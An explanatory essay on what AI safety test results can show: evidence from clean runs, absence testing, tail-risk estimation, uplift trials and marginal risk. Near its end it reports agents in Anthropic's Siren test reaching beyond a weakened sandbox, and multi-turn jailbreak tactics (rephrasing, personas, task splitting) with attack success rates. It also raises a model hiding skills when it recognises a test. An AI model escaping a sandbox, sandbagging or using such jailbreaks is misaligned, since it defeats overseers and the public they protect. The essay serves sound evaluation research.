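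Kaur finds that when the risky system's harm rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the safer hypothesis as a run with one harmful output. Both results favor that hypothesis because the risky system should have produced about five harmful outputs. When the harm rate is 0.1%, one harmful output is evidence against the system, and it is stronger than the evidence a clean run provides in its favor.

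### When trials repeat one another

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template or by rewording a single request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of trials in a group of related ones and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The answer is the effective sample size.

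In the imagined clean run, M fails all ten attempts on each of 40 networks, 400 in total. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.75%. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is about 210 and the bound rises to 1.4%. If M always failed for the same reason on a given network, ρ would be 1, the 400 attempts would count as only 40 independent ones, and the bound would be about 7%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is only an approximation, but positive correlation always makes a clean result weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would provide.

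Developers rarely publish enough information to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt. The failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were bad. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were.

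### Better tests and positive controls

A developer can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break a risky system in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable system in 10%. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A list of prompts that elicits harm from the risky system 0.1% of the time, and from the acceptable one half as often, would by Kaur's calculation need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

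A team's high success rate isn't enough to make its failures strong evidence that a system is acceptable. If the team breaks 90% of risky systems but also 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is still two-thirds as likely with a risky system as with an acceptable one (a ratio of 0.67). Even five such failures provide less evidence than one failure by the team that distinguishes the two kinds of system well. (All these rates are invented for illustration.) The published figure for an attack method is usually its success rate, which alone doesn't show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

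The campaign counts as one trial, however many requests the attackers make. They choose each request based on the last response, so the requests aren't independent tests. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

Testers can estimate how often a procedure detects a real danger by trying it on a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. If they can't draw the ability out of the control, failing to draw it out of a new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it. They also need to test the control repeatedly. A team that succeeds in ten campaigns out of ten can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that its success rate on the control is at least 74%. The testers also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model, which Kaur considers harder to estimate. In the sandbagging contest,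 for example, the blue team at first accused honest models at least as readily as sandbaggers, so its accusations didn't help identify the sandbaggers.

Evaluators who use a positive control assume that the new model would reveal the ability as readily as the control does. Developers may make a control by training a model to have a dangerous skill and use it when asked. A new model that recognises the test and hides the same skill would be much harder to catch, so the test's success rate on the control would make a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is.

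### Claiming that an ability is absent

Developers can formally test whether a dangerous capability is absent, rather than just report that they didn't see it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from a safety threshold p₀ and use a one-sided test to determine whether the number of successes in n trials is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below p₀. The developer has to supply evidence of absence, and an inconclusive result doesn't count.

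With the usual 5% error limit, 299 trials without a success are enough to support a claim that a model's true success rate is below 1%. But a single success would fail the model, so this test can fail models whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. With 473 trials, the developer can allow one success and keep the same error limit. Longer tests can allow more successes, so they are more likely to pass a model whose true rate is below the threshold but above zero.

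Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test. Testers update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it crosses one of two limits fixed beforehand. The researchers report that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. The test cannot certify a 1% threshold on fewer than 299 clean trials, because a model exactly at the threshold would pass such a run more than 5% of the time. The saving must therefore be relative to longer tests that tolerate some successes. The guarantee does not hold if testers instead stop whenever the results look good.

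A developer that checks many abilities has more chances to be wrong. If 20 abilities are all exactly at the threshold and the developer tests each with a 5% error limit, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the error limit by the number of abilities, which here lowers it to 0.25% for each and raises the number of clean trials needed per ability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and another, due to Simes. The correction matters when the developer acts on each finding separately, for example by leaving out the safeguard for every ability it has declared absent. If the developer releases the model only when all 20 tests come out clean, a mistaken release in this example would require all 20 tests to miss an ability, so the uncorrected tests are strict enough.

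However, nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Colombi and colleagues, who study problems such as how many species a survey has missed, show why this matters. If there are M possible categories, each either present or absent in each of n samples, a Bonferroni-style bound on the frequency of the most common unseen category is ln(M/0.05)/n. With 2,100 samples, the bound is 0.14% for a single category and 0.36% for 100 categories. When the number of categories is unlimited, they prove that no useful bound can rest on the sample size alone. Statisticians can still get a bound from the pattern of what they observed, but a completely clean safety test has no such pattern.

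Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked an ability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is easy to believe for agent tasks, which testers often run only a few dozen times. If a model fails all forty trials of a task, its true success rate could still be about 7%.

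### Testing a task in stages

Testers can make better use of a few dozen runs by dividing a long task into stages. Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for dangerous-capability tests. They placed the agent at the start of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and ran it several times from there. On one four-stage task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage.

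In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use this record to work out what staged tests can establish. If an agent failed all forty runs of the whole task, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at the 97.5% confidence level they use. If the forty failures were instead split evenly across four stages, the worst case consistent with the results would be a success rate of 8.8% at every stage. An agent that must pass all four in a row would then have at most a 0.088⁴ chance of success, or about 0.006%. This bound is more than a thousand times lower than the one from whole-task runs.

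That figure is for a single pass through the task, and an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends on what it loses when it fails. Let p be the success rate at each of k stages and B the total number of attempts at individual stages. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is approximately

- Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning;
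- (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps the progress it has made.

They then calculated how many attempts the same 40 failures could cover while keeping the chance of completion below 1%. If a failure resets all progress, a mathematical bound covers 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the 40 failures cover only 10 attempts. For M, the first case is a hospital that detects a failed move and expels the intruder, and the second is one where the intruder can stay on a compromised machine and try again. The gap grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a risk limit of one in 10,000, the testers would need about 1,200 clean stage tests if failures reset progress, and about 16 million if they don't.

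The calculation assumes that the agent's success rate at each stage in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier. The stage tests can't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, if it finds a route that skips a stage, or if one hidden factor makes several stages easy at once. For example, if M can pass either of two stages only for the 5% of users who own a certain tool, tests with randomly chosen users would show a 5% success rate at each stage, and multiplying would give 0.25%. But M would pass both stages for the same 5% of users, so its true success rate would be 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that estimates from stages can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

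### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A clean result shows only that the model passed every trial. The model may have come close to failing some of them, and testers can use how close it came to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a single response to each request can miss harmful answers. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

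Drawing 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. In symbols, the estimated rate from k responses is

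(1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where hᵢ is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and P and Q are its probabilities under the original and altered models. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, the method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

Importance sampling depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of failure as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces some of them, the corrections for those failures become enormous and the estimate can become unreliable. A tester who draws none of those failures will get a figure that is much too low. Similarly, methods that search for dangerous requests often find none that trigger the rarest harms and return an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models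 with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's weights, which few outside evaluators have.

Another approach, splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. Testers estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. *SCARCE* (2026) calculates that direct sampling would need about 100 million trials to estimate such a rate well, whereas splitting needs a fixed number per step. At 1,000 trials per step, the total is 6,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea within a single response, giving more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the harmful outcome.

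Kaur's boundary applies to clean results from independent pass-or-fail trials, so it doesn't rule out estimates that use this extra information. But splitting needs a measure of how close each trial came to the harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies excessively long and repetitive answers, where this is simple to measure. Eshra and colleagues could estimate rates with as few as 200 queries. Measuring how close a failed answer came to a working weapon design is much harder. They also generated their prompts artificially, and they say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

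A developer preparing a release also wants to know about requests it hasn't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test request is to produce the harmful output, even if it never did so in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare events such as record floods, suggests the pattern

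−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵈ,

where Q(n) is the highest probability to expect among n requests. The researchers estimate C and d from the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If Q is that chance, −ln Q has halved from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will produce the output 10% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 32% of the time. A developer that sampled one response to each of its 1,000 requests would probably have seen a clean result.

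Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical model underestimated the risk 72% of the time. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were still accurate.

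The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that test and real requests come from the same distribution. Small changes in wording can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrase of one request raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Their forecasts for unseen paraphrases were still reliable when the test sample came from the same collection. But attackers can use requests from outside that collection and change them after seeing what works.

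Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the method to work beyond that range, but generating the millions or billions of requests needed to find out was too expensive. For a developer with 1,000 test requests, the checked range ends at a million requests. The imagined service, with 10 million requests a day, would pass that in under two and a half hours.

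## From ability to added harm

M's developer could measure M's ability perfectly and still not know how many more hospitals would lose their patient records after a release. The answer depends on how many criminals try, how often they would have succeeded without M, and how much damage each success does. A simple expression combines these:

expected added harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tools people already have, p₁ is the chance once they also have the new system, and D is the average damage from a success.

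Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success. On average, one succeeds each year. If the new system triples the chance to 0.3%, two more succeed. For a much harder crime with the same number of attempts, the chance might be one in a million. Tripling it adds 0.002 successes a year, or one every 500 years. The chance of success triples in both cases, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of added harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

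The harder crime may still matter as much, because the added harm would be the same if each success did 1,000 times the damage.

The expression also assumes that the system changes only the chance of success, but an easier crime may attract more criminals. If attempts rose to 1,500 a year in the first case, there would be 4.5 successes, or 3.5 more than before. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that developers who ignore attackers' incentives can underestimate how likely harm is. Developers can also overestimate how large the harm will be and how soon it will come if they ignore the obstacles in society that slow it down.

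### What each factor needs

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it | What a capability score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | Crime and incident records, intelligence about groups and their motives | Nothing directly |
| p₁ − p₀, change in the chance of success | Past cases, trials with human participants, expert estimates | Part of the evidence about p₁ |
| D, damage per success | Losses in past attacks, models of how the harm would spread | Nothing directly |

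A capability score provides only part of what is needed to estimate even the middle factor. M's score of 26 networks out of 40 comes from working alone in a simulation, whereas p₁ is about a criminal using M against a real hospital. The score also gives no information about p₀. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as standing on a partly built ladder, where AI adds some rungs but others are still missing. An expert may already have the rungs that a model supplies, while a beginner may gain them and still be far from the top. A developer therefore has to estimate the change from p₀ to p₁ separately for each kind of attacker.

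*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement for every step of a scenario, and then estimate what the models add. The procedure is harder to apply when an AI system causes harm on its own initiative, because there is no earlier rate to start from. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses similar evidence to convert capability results into risk estimates for biological attacks. Such estimates are limited by the historical record, which contains few biological attacks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts also find it hard to set credible baselines in biology, partly because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down.

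Older industries set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show mainly that a harm is possible and often leave out outside factors, such as who the attackers are, which makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. The objection seems right, although aviation regulators have decades of flight records and AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability thresholds are easier to test, and developers may have to rely on them until they have better evidence about the other factors.

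### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is the most direct way to estimate p₁ and p₀. The organisers recruit people similar to the attackers they are worried about, give some of them an AI system, and compare how many in each group complete a task.

Researchers randomly assign people to use the AI system or to join a comparison group, because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined than those who don't. The comparison group gets ordinary tools such as search engines and videos. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the AI system would include help that anyone could find online. The endpoint, the outcome that counts as success, should be as close as possible to the real task. In the 2024 RAND trial, the endpoint was the quality of written plans, but someone can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out.

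The organisers also register the main endpoint before they see the results, so they can't pick the most striking outcome afterwards. Where possible, graders don't know which group produced each result.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

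The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI.

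The main endpoint was completing the process's three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did slightly better on several other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

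Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint, but it uses much more of the data.

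### What the null result excludes

The trial found no significant difference on its main endpoint, but the interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. Taking the internet group's 6.6% success rate at face value, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is evidence against AI tripling the success rate, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which is inside the interval.

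The low completion rates are the main reason. Given how rarely the internet group succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If novices completed the task once in a thousand attempts, detecting a doubling would take about 18,500 people in each group. Trials therefore can't directly measure changes in very small chances of success, so their organisers have to choose a task that more people can finish.

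In the first invented case, where one of 1,000 attempts succeeds in a typical year, a ratio of 1.42 would add 0.42 successes a year, with an interval from 0.26 fewer to 1.62 more. In the one-in-a-million case, even the upper limit adds less than 0.002. These calculations assume that the ratio for laboratory tasks also applies to real attempts. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. A real attempt might fail at a stage where AI gives no help. It might also last much longer than eight weeks, which could give people who had made early progress with AI time to finish.

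The trial is also weak evidence about later models. The models of mid-2025 often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better models could avoid those errors, and more practised users could make more use of images. GPT-5 became available only six weeks into the trial, and participants had Claude Opus 4.1 for the final few days. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

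Since p₁ depends on the model, the estimate of uplift goes out of date each time the model improves substantially. The internet group's results should stay valid for longer. For example, they suggest that novices using ordinary sources can learn to grow cells more often than the organisers expected, so a later model that teaches this skill may add less than one would expect from its test scores.

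### When the outcome is easy to observe

Large trials of persuasion are much easier to run, because researchers can observe the outcome within minutes and without danger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to give away real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. They could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

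Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is less certain than the difference. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as high as 11.6 pence, which would bring the ratio below two.

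The donation trial's result is much more precise than the laboratory result. All 2,888 participants in the trial provided a useful measurement, whereas only nine people completed the core laboratory sequence. The trial also measured actual donations, so nobody had to infer them from success at a proxy task.

However, the trial doesn't estimate added harm. Donating to a charity is not a harm, and people may guard their savings or their votes more carefully than a £1 bonus. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In separate experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. It was still detectable then, unlike the effect of human persuaders.

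The number of attempts may matter more than how often each one succeeds. Human campaigns need a person for every conversation, and AI removes that limit. But a campaign still has to get people to talk to its system, and the political conversations in these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, with paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. The right comparison is the human canvassers if AI replaces them, or the control group if the campaign uses AI to contact people whom nobody would otherwise have contacted.

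### The case for marginal risk

The marginal-risk argument is that the harm a model adds depends on what would happen without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument for models with published weights. They ask how much such a model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. If a model gives someone biological information that is already on Wikipedia, its answer may look alarming in a test but add almost nothing to the danger.

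Kapoor and colleagues propose that an analyst first describe the threat and the people behind it, the existing risk and the existing defences, and only then say what the model adds. The analyst should then consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, and state the assumptions behind the assessment. When they compared seven published studies of misuse with this procedure, six were incomplete. They noted that these six studies alone couldn't show an increase in risk, though the gaps didn't make them wrong. Incomplete studies also can't show that the added risk is low.

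In one of their two worked examples, sexual images made of real people without consent, they judged that open models added considerable risk. Older software could produce such images, but the new models made it much easier, and defences were weak. In the other, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no successful misuse. They assumed, however, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it is harder to accept after Astra found previously unknown flaws in V8, even though Astra's weights are not public.

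The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their procedure as a complete way to decide whether to release a system. The procedure doesn't weigh the benefits of release, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### The shifting baseline

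The main objection is that risk can grow a great deal without any single release appearing to add much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer allows a release if it adds fewer than 0.5 successful attacks a year compared with the best model already available. Twelve models are then released in turn, and each adds 0.4. All twelve pass, but together they add 4.8 successful attacks a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

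The problem becomes worse when companies compare themselves with one another. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic has made a related comparison, claiming that other models matched the flagged output of its Fable 5 model. Even when such comparisons are accurate, they can let every company use the others' releases to justify its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that if companies may also count the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

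The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. One commenter replies that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The author answers with an example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. If the risk is of a catastrophe that any one of them could cause, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 96%. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points. The figures are extreme, but they show that marginal risks can be small because the total is already very high.

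One response is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. In the twelve-model example, a fixed baseline with the same limit would stop the second release, because the first two models together add 0.8. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

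A fixed baseline, such as 2023, may stop a release that would add no risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one may protect nobody. The baseline also becomes less realistic over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools to create their comparison group, and few real attackers would now work without them. A comparison with 2023 estimates how much risk AI has added since then, while a comparison with today's models estimates how much this release would add. A developer needs the comparison with today's models to judge the effect of its own decision, but developers and regulators also need the comparison with 2023 to notice risk accumulating across releases.

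An uplift trial could supply both figures if it had three groups, one with ordinary tools, one with existing models and one with the new model. It would be expensive because it would need larger groups than the laboratory trial. Those groups were already too small, and the difference between two recent models is probably smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it.

The comparison with today's models also assumes that those models will stay available. If a company withdraws a closed model or strengthens its protections, a rival's release that relied on the comparison would add more risk than it seemed to. For published weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each release against the one before a "slippery slope", because every release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

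Absolute limits on risk, like those in aviation, would avoid the choice of baseline, but they would require estimates of total risk, and GovAI considers marginal risk generally easier to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low as models improve. For M, that might mean hospitals with tested backups and staff who watch for intruders. Those measures would reduce p₁ and D without changing M or its test score.

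## Whether results carry over from the test to the place of use

M's testers gave it a command line, the usual attack tools and ten attempts on each simulated network. After release, someone may use an updated version of M that was never tested on those networks, through an app, in Portuguese, an hour into a conversation. To apply the test result to that use, the developer needs either a reason to think these differences don't matter or an estimate of how much they do.

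### The linking assumption

Kaur lets Q be the mix of inputs in the test, P the mix of inputs in use, and h(x) the chance that input x leads to harm. A clean result on inputs drawn from Q gives an upper bound on the average of h under Q, but it bounds the average under P only if we add an assumption that links P to Q, which Kaur calls a linking assumption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses every harmful request sent as a single message but complies with 40% of those that come at the end of a long conversation. The developer tests 3,000 harmful single messages, and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the compliance rate for such messages is about 0.1%. After release, 30% of harmful requests come at the end of long conversations and the rest are single messages, so the model complies with 12% of all harmful requests (0.3 ×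 0.4). That is 120 times the bound, even though the developer's statistics were correct. Testing another 100,000 single messages would only tighten the bound for single messages, where the true compliance rate is already zero.

A test with very few long conversations would hardly do better. If one input in 10,000 were a long conversation, a test of 3,000 inputs would contain none about three-quarters of the time.

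Developers can make the assumption explicit. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

average of h under P ≤ w × average of h under Q.

If w is 10, a bound of 0.1% in the test becomes a bound of 1% in use. In the invented case, no finite w exists because the test included no long conversations. A developer could instead test each kind of input separately and weight the results by how common it expects each kind to be. Either way, the developer has to forecast how people will use the model.

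Both calculations also assume that the same input leads to the same behaviour in testing and in deployment. That assumption can fail if the deployed model has different tools or instructions, if a filter blocks some of its answers, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

### What changes after the test

Some changes make a model more capable, and others change how likely it is to give a harmful answer. Capability and the likelihood of harmful answers don't always rise or fall together.

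| What differs in use | Ability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and surrounding software | Rises with better software, falls in a bare chat window | Either way |
| Instructions | Either way | Either way |
| Longer conversations | Either way: users can correct mistakes, but the model can lose track | Usually rise if the user is trying to get round a refusal |
| Language | Falls where training text is scarce | Either way: the model may miss the harm in a request or give an unusable answer |
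| Ordinary users | Falls, since few of them are as good at elicitation as testers | Fall, since few of them want anything harmful |
| Attackers | Rises, if they have more time or better methods than the testers | Rise, since attackers repeat whatever works |
| Safeguards | Little change in the model itself | Fall, if the testers had switched the safeguards off |
| Later updates | Usually rises | Either way |

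The software around a model can greatly affect its score. On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with standard test software that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material available to it as it works.

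The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer whose software has those features. It is also the relevant one for an inability argument, because an attacker has no reason to use the less effective set-up.

Tools can make a model less likely to refuse requests, as well as more capable. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds that models that handle both images and text behave less safely with tools than without them. The researchers kept the instructions as similar as they could, but note that the remaining differences between the two settings may have affected how often the models refused.

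In Siren, a test by Anthropic, the behaviour of Claude models depended heavily on their instructions. The models were given routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with something useful placed just outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach what was there, 21–32% of the time. When the standing instructions described the sandbox and its rules, this fell to about 2% or less. A tester who included those instructions would greatly underestimate how often a model does this for a customer who leaves them out, at least in scenarios like these. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that neither figure is an estimate for everyday use. The scenarios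 were designed to tempt the models and ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products.

A developer can't assume that a new version of a model will behave at least as well as the version it tested. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research group FAR.AI measured how often models agree to argue for things like mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 35% of cases, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in almost all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved over the same period, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%.

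In languages with less training text, both the model and the grading may fail. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a trial in which language models graded answers to prompts in African languages. For unsafe prompts, up to 70% of the judgments failed or were blocked, even though the researchers had told the models they were acting as judges. An answer can also be harmless only because it is incoherent or in the wrong language. If graders count such answers as refusals, the model will look safer than it is, and an update that improves its command of the language may make it more dangerous.

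### Attackers who don't stop at one refusal

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared attacks made in a single request with attacks made over a longer conversation, using 15 closed models from five companies. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so stands to gain if buyers think models need extra protection. They sent 2,006 separate prompts to each model and ran 1,456 conversations across all the models. In the conversations, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker got the forbidden answer.

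| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. Cisco calls Nova 2 Lite the clearest example of this reversal. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite, although Gemini gave in far more often than Nova when an attacker kept trying.

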